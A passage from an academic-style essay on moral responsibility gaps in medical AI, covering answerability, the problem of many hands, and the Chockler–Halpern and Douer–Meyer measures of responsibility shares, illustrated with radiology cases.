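Most philosophers don't recognise strict answerability as a form of moral responsibility, so Kiener has to argue for it. He starts with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do something they had reason to do, the reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver had an obligation to guard against hitting people, and although he took every precaution, he hit a child. If he dismissed this as bad luck, he would show disrespect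 for the family and hurt them further. Kiener concludes that the next best thing for the driver includes answering the family's questions. He thinks strict answerability best explains what the driver owes, though he doesn't regard the argument as conclusive.

The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a blameless accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener's strongest evidence against this view is that a driver who refused to speak to the parents would seem callous. But Shoemaker could accept that the driver ought to speak to them out of decency, without accepting that the driver is responsible for the death.

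If Kiener is right, responsibility spreads widely, because engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users all have obligations to guard against the harm a system might do, and many of them contribute to it when it happens. Each is answerable for the whole outcome, however many others contributed. Kiener allows that someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may make sense to approach them first. He excludes people whose actions made no difference because something else caused the harm first, so an on-call radiologist who would also have missed the bleed, but never saw the scan, would have no obligation to answer to the family.

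He thinks this abundance creates a dilemma, because nobody has the means to question everyone who is answerable, but picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) also moves the debate in this direction by arguing that AI's responsibility gap reduces to either the problem of many hands or the question of whether groups can be responsible.

Kiener expects critics to say that blame is still missing. He replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they contribute to, it's unclear what blame would add, unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault. This is a large concession to Matthias, because it accepts that nobody deserves blame when everyone took care. Kiener disagrees with him about whether anyone needs to. Victims often want more than an explanation, as Danaher's retribution gap illustrates. Steven Kraaijeveld replies that the desire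 to punish is a poor guide to who deserves punishment. That seems right, but it doesn't show that an explanation would satisfy the victims.

Kiener's account is harder to apply in medicine for two reasons. He sets aside how people can be responsible for what they fail to do, but many diagnostic errors are omissions, as when the software doesn't flag a bleed and the radiologist doesn't see it. His account also makes people answerable who have almost nothing to say, such as a labeller who marked one of the thousands of old scans used to train the software. Kiener accepts that "I did my best, but I failed" may be enough of an answer, but a grieving family might not gain much from hearing it.

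### Whether a gap does any harm

Peter Königs accepts that AI may create responsibility gaps but asks why they would be a problem. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, quotes his response to what Königs considers the most compelling worry, that people will have no incentive to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it. Königs argues that a gap can arise only when the harm wasn't due to carelessness or malice. A negligent developer is still to blame, however independently the machine behaved, so developers still have a reason to take care.

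Huzeyfe Demirtas also argues that the gap is unproblematic, and adds that it is neither new nor avoidable. He imagines a soldier who takes all reasonable precautions before shooting an arrow into a war zone, where it kills someone. The soldier isn't responsible for the death, and Demirtas thinks the same is true if the soldier deploys an AI system that unexpectedly malfunctions.

Champagne thinks Königs contradicts himself. Champagne argues that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, like a calamity and unlike a hurricane, which can be harmless if it is far out at sea. Responsibility is good because it lets people direct blame and punishment in ways that discourage harm, and a gap is its absence. Anyone who accepts that responsibility gaps exist has therefore accepted that there is a problem. Champagne adds that if Matthias had called it "the responsibility problem", nobody could have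 said that it existed but wasn't a problem.

That argument depends heavily on how the term is defined. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that people's robust intuitions call for. Someone who uses this definition can accept the mismatch and conclude that the intuitions are wrong. Even if every gap is bad in some way, the good done by a tool that saves many lives might far outweigh it, in which case Königs could still tell people not to worry.

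Champagne also has a very different kind of machine in mind. He objects to Demirtas's example because arrows don't make decisions, and suggests comparing AI to the living bullets in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which can choose their own direction. He uses "autonomous robot" to mean one with something like free will, which he says nobody has built yet. He doesn't count a robot as truly autonomous if its manufacturer had any input into what it did. A bleed detector with a threshold that the hospital can adjust falls far short of this standard, so Champagne gives no reason to doubt Königs's claim that its makers can foresee and limit the risk.

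A better objection to Königs is that carelessness may be hard to prove. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, warn that opaque systems make it almost impossible to prove afterwards which wrongful act led to a particular injury. If so, a careless developer may look as innocent as a careful one. The threat of blame gives developers a reason to take care only if someone is reasonably likely to discover their carelessness.

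The handbook chapter that discusses the driver with epilepsy also considers what people would lose if nobody were responsible. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent a recurrence, and a programmer can do that by correcting a faulty system even if there is nobody to punish. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, and the chapter points out that a funeral does this without naming a culprit. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* does not claim that a gap would never matter.

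A 2012 case offers some support for this. A New York City hospital mistakenly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who soon died of sepsis. The hospital then changed its discharge policy and added checklists. Lang and colleagues see the change both as protection for later patients and as something the hospital owed to the boy and his family. The hospital could serve both purposes without punishing anyone, but it had to treat the mistake as its own. A hospital that believed its software was entirely the developer's responsibility might not do that.

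Danaher went further in 2022 and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, where every option means giving up something morally important, and making these choices can be a heavy burden. They may deceive themselves about how bad the options are, hand the decision to someone else, or accept responsibility and live with it. Giving the decision to a machine might relieve people of the burden rather than move it to another person, but only if they accept that nobody is then responsible in the way a human decision-maker would have been.

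A doctor who has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it might be grateful for this. But a person still has to decide what the machine will aim for. Setting the bleed detector's threshold is a tragic choice of the kind Danaher describes. The software applies the threshold to each scan, but the hospital still bears the burden of having chosen it. A gap here would also spare the wrong people, because the radiologist and the emergency physician would still have to face the patient, while the managers who made the choice could forget about it.

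### Who should have had control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think that the debate focuses too much on missing blame and that the real problem is misplaced control. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is difficulty identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment occurs when control isn't distributed as it should be.

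The distinction is useful because a control misalignment can exist before anyone is hurt. Suppose the hospital expects its radiologists to catch the software's errors but lets only the developer's technician change the threshold. Radiologists who notice too many false alarms can't adjust it to reduce them. The hospital could correct that before anyone is injured and it has to ask who deserves the blame. But someone would still have to decide how control should be distributed, and that may be as controversial as the question of blame.

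Verdicchio and Perin argue that an AI system can't be responsible because it isn't aware of its decisions as its own, so punishing it would mean nothing to it or to society. They conclude that the duties must fall on people, and propose that designers, manufacturers, distributors and users each have specific duties of due diligence to assess the risks and supervise the system. After an injury, an investigator could ask whether each of them had done their part.

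Verdicchio and Perin apply a principle from teamwork to doctors who use diagnostic software. Members of a surgical team may trust their colleagues to do their jobs without constantly checking on them, unless there is a concrete sign that someone is failing. They must then act to prevent harm. Similarly, a doctor could normally rely on the software but would sometimes have a duty to overrule it. The doctor might be at fault for using it outside its approved purpose, or for trusting it despite serious and concrete doubts. If an imaging system missed a cancer and the doctor had no such warning, the doctor would usually not be at fault. This rule is more generous than the one in the clinician's dilemma, where the clinician is at fault whenever the decision turns out badly.

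The paper acknowledges that the proposal assumes the software is normally reliable, which may be premature for some systems, and that doctors can hardly notice signs of an error unless they check the output. There is another weakness in the case of the radiologist who deferred about the tumour. The radiologist had a concrete doubt, having looked at the X-ray and suspected cancer, but had good reason to trust the software more than their own eyes. If such a doubt is enough to trigger the duty, doctors must overrule the software whenever they disagree with it, and patients lose the benefit of its greater accuracy. If it isn't, a doctor could ignore a correct suspicion without being at fault. The principle needs a rule for how strong a doubt has to be, which probably depends on how often the doctor and the software are each right when they disagree.

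Verdicchio and Perin also reject full automation in medicine, mainly for two reasons. An attacker can reverse the software's classification of an image by altering a few pixels, in a way nobody would notice. Patients also have a right to an explanation, and Verdicchio and Perin think this requires a doctor who takes an active part in every decision. They put little weight on two other arguments, that software learns from imperfect human data and that medicine may need creativity. They reply that software may still be more accurate than doctors and that AI systems can also produce surprising solutions.

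These objections seem to rule out Vara's software, which reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them. The security argument favours keeping a human reader, because changes that fool the software may leave a tumour visible to a radiologist. The argument from explanation is weaker. Alex London points out that doctors often can't say why a drug works or how they reached an overall impression of a patient. Verdicchio and Perin reply that a doctor can at least guide the patient through the evidence and the available care. But a woman who knew the software's error rate, agreed to its use and could ask for a radiologist instead might reasonably feel she had all the explanation she needed.

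### Volunteering to answer for the harm

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, supposes for the sake of argument that advanced AI creates responsibility gaps, and asks whether people can fill them by saying that they take responsibility. Some statements change what people may or must do just because someone makes them. A patient's consent to an operation, for example, gives the surgeon permission to perform it. Kiener thinks taking responsibility can work in a similar way.

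Kiener rejects an earlier proposal by Champagne and Ryan Tonkens. They hold that a military commander can and must accept liability in advance, including blame and punishment, for any harm that autonomous weapons under their command might cause. He thinks people should take on answerability instead, and that they can do so before or after the harm. A head of radiology who said "I will answer for this" would owe the family an explanation, but would not be volunteering for punishment.

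The obvious objection is that if nobody was responsible yesterday, it is hard to see how a statement could make someone responsible today. Kiener can reply with his later argument that there is an abundance of responsible people. If many people are already answerable, the head of radiology isn't creating responsibility from nothing. By stepping forward, the head lets the family direct its questions to one person without unfairly singling that person out. This account of what such a statement does is more believable, but it applies only to people who were already answerable.

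Trystan Goetze thinks that computing professionals must take responsibility for harm caused by the systems they design, even if they aren't to blame for it. He argues that "moral entanglement" connects them to these systems and creates this requirement. He develops an account of vicarious responsibility, which is responsibility for what someone or something else does, as when a parent apologises for a window that their child has broken. It seems natural that a company's chief designer should feel responsible in this way for a diagnostic tool, but it is less clear that a programmer should if they worked on one small component and left years before the hospital bought the tool.

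Lang and colleagues divide the work. They identify four gaps that opaque healthcare AI may create, and say who should take on each of them:

| Gap | What people expect someone to do | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee when and for whom the tool will be wrong, and prevent the harm | Developers |
| Explanatory | Explain to the patient or family how the tool reached its result | Clinicians and the hospital |
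| Retrospective accountability | Answer for the harm, for instance by apologising or paying compensation | Clinicians and the hospital |
| Corrective | Prevent the same error from happening again | Developers |

In the tumour case, the radiologist would tell the patient that they had relied on technology that is rarely wrong, and would apologise for the harm this caused. The hospital might help cover the family's losses. The developer would study the error and try to improve the software. None of them would be to blame, but Lang and colleagues think it would be wrong of them to refuse, because they all chose to build or use a tool they knew they couldn't fully understand. They call this "forced supererogation", the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's term for having to choose between doing something especially praiseworthy and doing something wrong but blameless.

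Part of the proposal is hard to reconcile with the argument for it. Lang and colleagues argue that gaps exist because people can't have a duty to do the impossible, and nobody can explain or reliably correct an opaque system. But volunteering doesn't make an impossible task possible. A radiologist who takes on the explanatory gap still can't say why the software called the tumour benign, though they can say why they trusted it. The developer can't promise that the error won't happen again, though it can retrain the model and test it on similar tumours. These steps are worthwhile, and since they are possible, people may have had an ordinary duty to take them all along.

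The proposal may also be unfair to the clinician. Lang and colleagues consider the objection that it puts the radiologist in a double bind, because the radiologist ought to defer to the more accurate system and then has to bear the burden when it is wrong. They answer that the burden is smaller when several parties share it, and that everyone involved knew the risks. However, a hospital can agree to those risks on behalf of staff who were never asked, so a junior radiologist who is required to use the software has not consented to them in the way that the managers who bought it have.

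The risks of an apology are also uneven, because the clinician apologizes in person and the family might treat that as an admission of fault and sue. Lang and colleagues reply that if the software reduces errors overall, clinicians should face fewer claims. That may be true of the profession as a whole, but it does little to help a radiologist whose apology is used as evidence in court.

Wiliński and Ranisch (2026) argue in *Meaningful Responsibilisation* that doctors can, and perhaps should, take on responsibility for what AI does to their patients, as an extension of their existing duties. To keep this reasonable, they propose that the doctor must have the relevant expertise and that the responsibility must fit the legal and moral duties of the doctor's professional role. They warn that doctors could otherwise become scapegoats. The expertise condition would seem to protect a radiologist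 at least from answering for a software error rate that nobody had told them about.

It's fair to ask clinicians to explain the decisions they controlled, including a decision to trust the software, but not to accept blame for the software's design or the hospital's settings. Calling the request voluntary doesn't make it much fairer if refusing would look callous to the family or disloyal to the employer. The hospital could avoid most of the unfairness by apologising in its own name and promising to pay any damages that result.

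### What the replies say about the brain bleed

The replies have different implications for the original CT case, where the radiologist overruled a correct flag, and the altered one, where the software missed a bleed that no competent radiologist could have seen:

| Reply | Original case | Altered case |
|---|---|---|
| People are responsible for the risks they knowingly take (the epilepsy argument) | The radiologist is responsible for the risk of overruling a flag, and the hospital for the risk it accepted when it set the threshold | The hospital and developer knew the tool would miss some bleeds, but nobody could foresee this kind of failure |
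| Ordinary practices and duties still apply (Tigard, Giubilini) | The family can demand reasons, and can blame anyone who was careless | Blame doesn't fit, but the doctors still have duties towards the patient |
| Many people are answerable (Kiener) | Both doctors owe an answer, and so does the hospital if its threshold contributed | The developer probably owes an answer as well, if failing to flag a bleed counts as contributing |
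| Gaps are harmless (Königs) | There is no gap if someone was careless | There is a gap, but it isn't much to worry about |
| Doctors may rely on others until there is a concrete warning (Verdicchio and Perin) | The radiologist had a warning; the emergency physician did too if they saw the flag | Neither doctor had a warning, so the inquiry turns to whether the developer and hospital did their part |
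| People should take on the missing responsibility (Lang and colleagues) | The radiologist didn't rely on the software, so ordinary responsibility covers most of the case | The doctors and hospital apologise and help the family, and the developer works on the error |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Whether the altered case is common depends on how many of a tool's errors reasonable testing would reveal. Königs's position depends on developers continuing to take care when they can't be blamed for accidents, and Kiener's depends on families rarely needing blame if they get honest answers. Lang and colleagues expect that clinicians who apologise won't be worse off. None of these writers settles these questions by argument, and studies of developers, families and lawsuits could show that any of them is wrong.

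Other disagreements are about what words mean. Almost everyone could agree that nobody in the altered case deserves blame and that the family should get an explanation. Kiener counts people who owe an explanation as responsible, so he finds many responsible people in a case where someone who reserves the word for blame would find none. Königs and Champagne could agree on every fact about the case and still disagree about whether "gap" implies that something is wrong.

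The disagreement between Strawson's followers and their opponents is harder to classify. Oimann and Tollon found no author who both gives priority to the practice of holding people responsible and believes in the gap. That makes sense, because if the practice comes first, a situation where old responses don't work is a reason to develop new ones. The disagreement also affects what an experiment can prove. Suppose most people in a study blame a careful radiologist for a missed bleed. Someone who thinks control and knowledge come first would conclude only that most people are mistaken. One of Strawson's followers would take the result as some evidence about whether the radiologist is responsible, but would still have to ask whether the blame was fitting.

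## The problem of many hands and ways to measure shares of responsibility

In the original CT case, the radiologist, the hospital and the emergency physician may all be responsible to some degree, and it is difficult to divide the responsibility among them. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson rejected the two usual responses to this problem of many hands.

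### The person at the top and the group as a whole

One common response is to blame the person at the top. A hospital's chief executive would answer for the alert threshold, the training and the radiologist's report. Thompson objects that this can punish someone who couldn't have prevented the harm. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, also observes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for other responsible people often stops there. The same could happen if a head of radiology followed Kiener's suggestion and volunteered to answer to the family. The offer is useful only if the answers include who chose the threshold and what the radiologists knew about it.

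Another response is to blame the organisation. A hospital can pay damages and change its procedures, which a single employee usually can't. Thompson accepts suing or fining the hospital but objects to stopping there, because every member is then equally to blame or equally excused. A radiologist who had complained for months about false alarms would be in the same position as the manager who ignored the complaints. Thompson thinks people who fight a policy are less responsible for it than people who push it through, according to a review of his work by Dobel (1988), *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*.

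Philosophers have argued about whether an organisation can be a moral agent. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because a fine can deter an organisation either way, and its individual members will still bear the consequences and have to carry out any reforms.

The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Its report cited a "failure of imagination" and said that "information was not shared". Thompson complains that readers can't tell who failed to share the information, and so can't tell which jobs need to change. A hospital inquiry that concluded only that "the alert was not acted on" would have the same defect. It would not distinguish a careless radiologist, who might need discipline, from a badly informed one, who needed to be told the tool's error rates.

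### Testing people's excuses

Thompson prefers to examine individuals one at a time. In his account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they were a cause of it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. A person counts as a cause if the outcome wouldn't have happened without their act or omission. This test is easy to pass, and several people in the CT case might pass it, so their responsibility would depend largely on whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

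The radiologist might say that any colleague on duty would have dismissed the flag too. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore still counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, leaving aside any other act that was enough to produce the same outcome. But if most competent radiologists would have dismissed the flag after a careful look, this one probably wasn't careless, which is a reason not to blame the radiologist even though their report was a cause of the injury.

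On Thompson's account, the hospital manager who chose the threshold can be responsible even if nobody could have predicted that this radiologist would dismiss this flag. It's enough that the manager should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, and a manager who knows that two flags in three are false should expect staff to start ignoring them. Smith and colleagues make the same point about developers when they call wrong outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable".

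People who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they had no control over what their options were. Thompson uses Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a decision, and others can judge it against the alternatives realistically available. The manager had to accept either more missed bleeds or more false alarms, but could perhaps have paid for second readings of disputed scans. The emergency physician had to choose between treating quickly and waiting, but may have had time to ask whether the software had flagged anything.

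Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It may be impossible to say who was responsible for "the patient's brain damage" as a whole, but much easier to say who should have told the radiologists how often a flag was right. Someone who contributed little can still be one of the main causes if they neglected a duty. Thompson's example is an oil company executive whose failures contributed less to a spill than the rig workers' actions did.

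People also keep their responsibility when they change jobs. As mayor of New York, Abe Beame inherited a fiscal crisis, and Thompson doesn't blame him for the steps he had to take to control it. But Beame had earlier been the city's budget director and controller, and Thompson gives him a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis. A manager who sets a bleed detector's threshold and then moves to another hospital is in a similar position.

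Thompson admits that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, an investigator using this method may identify every individual mistake and find that together they seem far too small for the harm. He later proposes appointing overseers who are responsible for finding and correcting flaws in the organisation. The mismatch is less obvious when one patient is injured, but it could be large when hundreds of hospitals use the same software, because one labeller's misunderstanding might contribute to many injuries.

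Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart use the term more narrowly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. They say the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual responsible. If the radiologist was careless, the original CT case doesn't fit this definition, although the hospital's part in it may still be unclear. The book also distinguishes five senses of responsibility and describes a version of the problem for each. If nobody was at fault but the emergency physician still owed the family an explanation, a case could therefore be a problem of many hands for blame but not for accountability.

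Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think other writers have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. In later work, Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from "fragmented" responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the original CT case looks fragmented. The radiologist is responsible for the mistaken report, and the hospital may be responsible for how little weight a correct warning carried.

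### Hospitals and software

The problem of many hands existed in medicine before AI. A patient's safety depends on clinicians, managers, regulators, equipment makers and professional bodies, each of which controls only part of it. If the same kind of error persists for years, it is hard to name anyone who should have stopped it. Even well-meant local projects can make care less safe. If every ward in a hospital introduces its own colour code for syringe labels, each ward might have fewer mix-ups among its permanent staff, but a nurse who moves between wards becomes more likely to give the wrong drug.

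Legal responsibility was also already spread out. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, give the example of German hospitals, where the head physician is legally responsible for a department and the management is responsible for its staff and equipment. The patient may also sue the attending physician personally. Depending on the contracts, any or all of them may be held responsible for a bad outcome.

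Software creates further obstacles to accountability. Programmers and customers often accept bugs as inevitable, so a company may not feel it has to answer for any particular one. Staff can blame the computer, which discourages people from asking who configured it. A company can also own a program and profit from it while disclaiming liability, in the licence, for the damage it does. After a missed bleed, the developer might say the miss was within the expected error rate, and the hospital might say the system hadn't flagged anything. Both could be right, but the family still wouldn't know whether the developer had tested the software properly or whether the hospital had chosen a sensible threshold.

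### A digital tumour board

A tumour board is a meeting where oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons discuss a cancer patient and agree on a treatment plan. Bleher and Braun describe a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer, a decision-support tool that scores radiotherapy, drug treatment and surgery. The developers trained it on doctors' past decisions, and it lists similar earlier cases. In Bleher and Braun's hypothetical case, the tool recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy. The clinician follows the recommendation, but surgery is too risky for this patient, who suffers serious harm. The clinician may have disagreed but deferred to the tool because it had always been right before.

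Bleher and Braun argue that such a tool spreads responsibility in three ways:

- **Causal:** The error might have come from the data, the training, the software or the way the clinician used it, and even the designers may be unable to trace it.
- **Moral:** The candidates now include developers, suppliers and hospital managers as well as the clinician.
- **Legal:** It may be unclear whether the attending physician, the head of department, the medical director or someone else has to compensate the patient.

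Earlier doctors also contribute to the tool's scores because it was trained on their choices, which may not have been the ones that helped their patients most. If those doctors often undertreated older women, the tool could repeat their mistake even if its developers and current users did everything else correctly.

Bleher and Braun treat a responsibility gap as the result of spreading responsibility badly, for instance when so many people could be responsible that nobody acts. They don't think that spreading responsibility in itself removes it. A hospital that spreads it well might even make the arrangement fairer than before, if the head of department and the developer now answer for things that used to fall on the attending physician.

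This is convincing for accountability and liability, because a hospital can decide in advance who will explain an error and who will pay for it. It is less convincing for blame. In the altered CT case, better management could ensure that the family got an explanation and compensation, but it couldn't make anyone blameworthy.

### Counting the changes needed

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a way to calculate each person's share of responsibility for an outcome. They start from the usual test for causation, under which a person's action is a cause only if the outcome would have been different had the person acted differently. This test fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, but it would be odd to conclude that none of the votes caused the victory.

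Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on this person. If the smallest such number is *k*, the person's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1).

Someone who isn't a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters already has a decisive vote and scores 1.

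Suppose a five-member tumour board votes 5–0 for the wrong treatment. Two other members would have to change their votes before a third could change the decision, so *k* is 2 and each member's responsibility score is 1/3. After a 4–1 vote, each member of the majority scores 1/2, and after a 3–2 vote, each scores 1. A member who votes for the wrong treatment scores less when more colleagues make the same mistake.

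The rule for combining decisions matters as much as the decisions themselves. Suppose that three radiologists each read a scan and all miss a bleed that any of them could have seen. Their scores depend on the hospital's rule for withholding t-PA:

| Rule | Other readings that would have to change | Each radiologist's score |
|---|---|---|
| One report of a bleed is enough to withhold the drug | 0 | 1 |
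| Two reports are needed | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three reports are needed | 2 | 1/3 |

The first rule is the safest for patients with a bleed, but it gives the radiologists the highest scores when all of them fail. The third is the most dangerous for these patients and gives the lowest scores. A hospital could lower every radiologist's score by adopting a worse rule, so a low score can indicate that the hospital chose a bad rule.

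The scores also don't add up to 1, so a court couldn't use them directly to divide damages. Under the first rule, the three radiologists' scores total 3, while those of the five members of the unanimous board total 5/3. Thompson, in *Restoring Responsibility*, likewise says that one official can be more responsible than another even if their degrees of fault don't match shares of compensation. Blame is no easier to divide. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out that if many people each get a little blame, someone still has to make sure it adds up to the right total.

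In the original CT case, the radiologist's report scores 1 if the emergency physician would have withheld t-PA on learning of a bleed. The decision to give the drug also scores 1. The hospital's score depends on what the radiologist would have done with a higher threshold or better training, which may be impossible to find out. If a higher threshold alone would have led the radiologist to trust the flag, and the software would still have flagged this scan, the choice of threshold scores 1. If the radiologist would have trusted the flag only with both a higher threshold and better training, the choice of threshold and the lack of training score 1/2 each.

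The person who builds the model therefore has considerable influence over the result. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. In the more detailed of their two models, Billy scores 0 because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy scores 1 if the model includes a situation where she doesn't throw and Billy misses, but only 1/2 if the modeller excludes that situation as unreasonable. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal or typical, because this is known to affect what people call a cause. An investigator who applied it to a hospital would have to decide what normal practice was, and the parties might disagree about that too.

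### Adding what the person knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that everyone knows all the facts. Chockler and Halpern account for uncertainty with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

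The same calculation works for the two hospitals in the earlier example. Suppose for simplicity that every patient with a clean report gets t-PA and that the drug seriously harms everyone who has a bleed. If a radiologist knows how often an overruled flag turns out to be right, their degree of blame for overruling one is about 1/20 at the hospital with the low threshold and 1/5 at the hospital with the high threshold. When the radiologist and the low-threshold software both find nothing, it is about 1/4,000.

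The altered CT case shows why both measures are needed. If a report of a bleed would have stopped the drug, the radiologist's clean report has a degree of responsibility of 1, even though no competent radiologist could have written a different one. The degree of blame would be close to zero, because the radiologist had almost no reason to expect a bleed.

This still leaves open whose knowledge to use. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure without knowing that it is dangerous for people with that condition. The patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what they believed, but quite high if they should have known about the side effect and checked. Similarly, a radiologist at the high-threshold hospital might wrongly assume that the software has a low threshold. The degree of blame is then 1/20 based on the radiologist's beliefs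 and 1/5 based on the true figures. The formula doesn't determine which to use, because that depends on whether the radiologist should have asked about the threshold or the hospital should have told them.

Even with the right figure, we couldn't tell whether the radiologist did anything wrong, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. A one-in-twenty risk of harm might be reasonable if the other nineteen patients would probably lose some brain function by waiting, but reckless if a second radiologist was free to look at the scan.

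### How much the software settles

Engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer think a score like Chockler and Halpern's is of limited use for designing systems because it assesses a single past outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) instead measures a person's average contribution over many decisions, based on how uncertain the final decision remains once the machine's output is known. If the output completely determines the decision, the human contributes nothing.

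For a tool that only classifies cases and leaves the decision to a person, the human share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

where Y is the machine's output and Z is the final decision. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability *p* of each possible result by −log₂ *p* and adds up the products. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands on heads has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the average entropy of the decision after learning the output.

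Suppose that the software flags half of all scans and that the clinician follows it equally often whether or not it flags a scan. Half of the final decisions then go each way, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the clinician follows the software 80% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, and the human share is 72%. Following it more often reduces the share quickly:

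| How often the clinician follows the software | Remaining uncertainty | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 72% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 29% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 8% |

These shares come from what the clinician does, but Douer and Meyer also calculate the share for a perfectly rational user who knows how good the machine is. In their main example, a weapon that classifies targets, they compare how well the human and the machine can each tell a target from something that resembles one. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human on their scale, the human share is below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, even though the human can overrule every output. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares such theoretical shares with people's actual behaviour and with how responsible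 they feel.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, since the human may have almost no effect on what happens. They warn that blaming this person for the outcome could expose them to self-blame and unjustified liability. This is a strong argument against adding a clinician to an accurate system just so that somebody signs the report.

The human share rises again if the human and the machine's designers have very different views about which mistakes are worse. When the machine is three times as good as the human and both sides weigh mistakes similarly, the human share is under 10%. If their decision thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten, it can rise to 40–50%, because a rational user relies less on a machine set to a different balance of risks. A radiologist who thinks the hospital's threshold produces far too many false alarms may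 similarly make more decisions alone, but a larger human share isn't always an improvement.

The calculation for a rational user assumes that the human and the machine look at unrelated evidence, such as a camera image and a radar signal. A radiologist and a bleed detector usually look at the same scan, so the radiologist may have less to add than the model implies. The model also leaves out time, so it can give the same share of responsibility to someone who must approve each action and someone who has only a few seconds to cancel it.

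A more basic difficulty is that the formula measures how well the software's output predicts the decision, regardless of the reason. Suppose one radiologist reads every scan without seeing the software's result and happens to agree with it 99% of the time, while another never looks at the scans and copies the result 99% of the time. If the software flags half the scans and each radiologist disagrees equally often with both kinds of result, both have a share of 8%, even though the first radiologist's agreement is useful evidence that the software is right and the second provides no check on it.

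A radiologist's share can also change when their behavior stays the same. Suppose the radiologist from the earlier example, who catches nine bleeds in ten and correctly clears 95% of the other scans, ignores the flags. Their share in deciding whether to report a bleed is about 86% at the low-threshold hospital and 79% at the high-threshold one. They write the same reports at both hospitals, but their share is lower at the second because the high-threshold flags predict those reports better.

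### Why a small share is not an excuse

A clinician with an 8% share can't simply claim to be 8% responsible for an injury, because the share is an average over many decisions, most of which probably harmed nobody. When a radiologist who follows the software 99% of the time departs from it, the report is the radiologist's own. The radiologist in the original CT case might have had a tiny average share, but the patient got t-PA because the radiologist overruled the flag.

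When the clinician follows a wrong output, their small share seems more relevant, but it may be small because they neglected a duty. The radiologist who copies the software's results could reduce their share to zero by copying all of them. If a small share were an excuse, radiologists could avoid blame by not looking at the scans. Scores of 1/3 don't excuse the five members of the tumour board either. Each had a duty to consider the patient's case, and a member who voted without reading the file neglected that duty however the others voted.

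A small share does sometimes point to a genuine excuse. If a hospital gave radiologists twenty seconds per scan and disciplined those who often disagreed with the software, they would probably follow it almost every time. It would be unfair to blame one of them for missing an error that took several minutes to find. Their excuse would be their lack of time and freedom, which falls under Thompson's question about compulsion. A radiologist with the same 8% share but plenty of time and no pressure to agree wouldn't have that excuse.

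The formula also doesn't show who is responsible for the rest. Douer and Meyer divide causal influence between a human and a machine, so a clinician's share of 8% leaves 92% for the software, which can't deserve blame. The people who labelled the scans, trained the software, approved it, bought it and chose its threshold all contributed to that 92%, as did the hospital managers who decided how long a radiologist could spend on each scan. To divide responsibility among them, an investigator would have to go back to Thompson's questions about what each person did, what they should have known and what else they could have done.

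## Mock-jury and vignette experiments on who gets the blame

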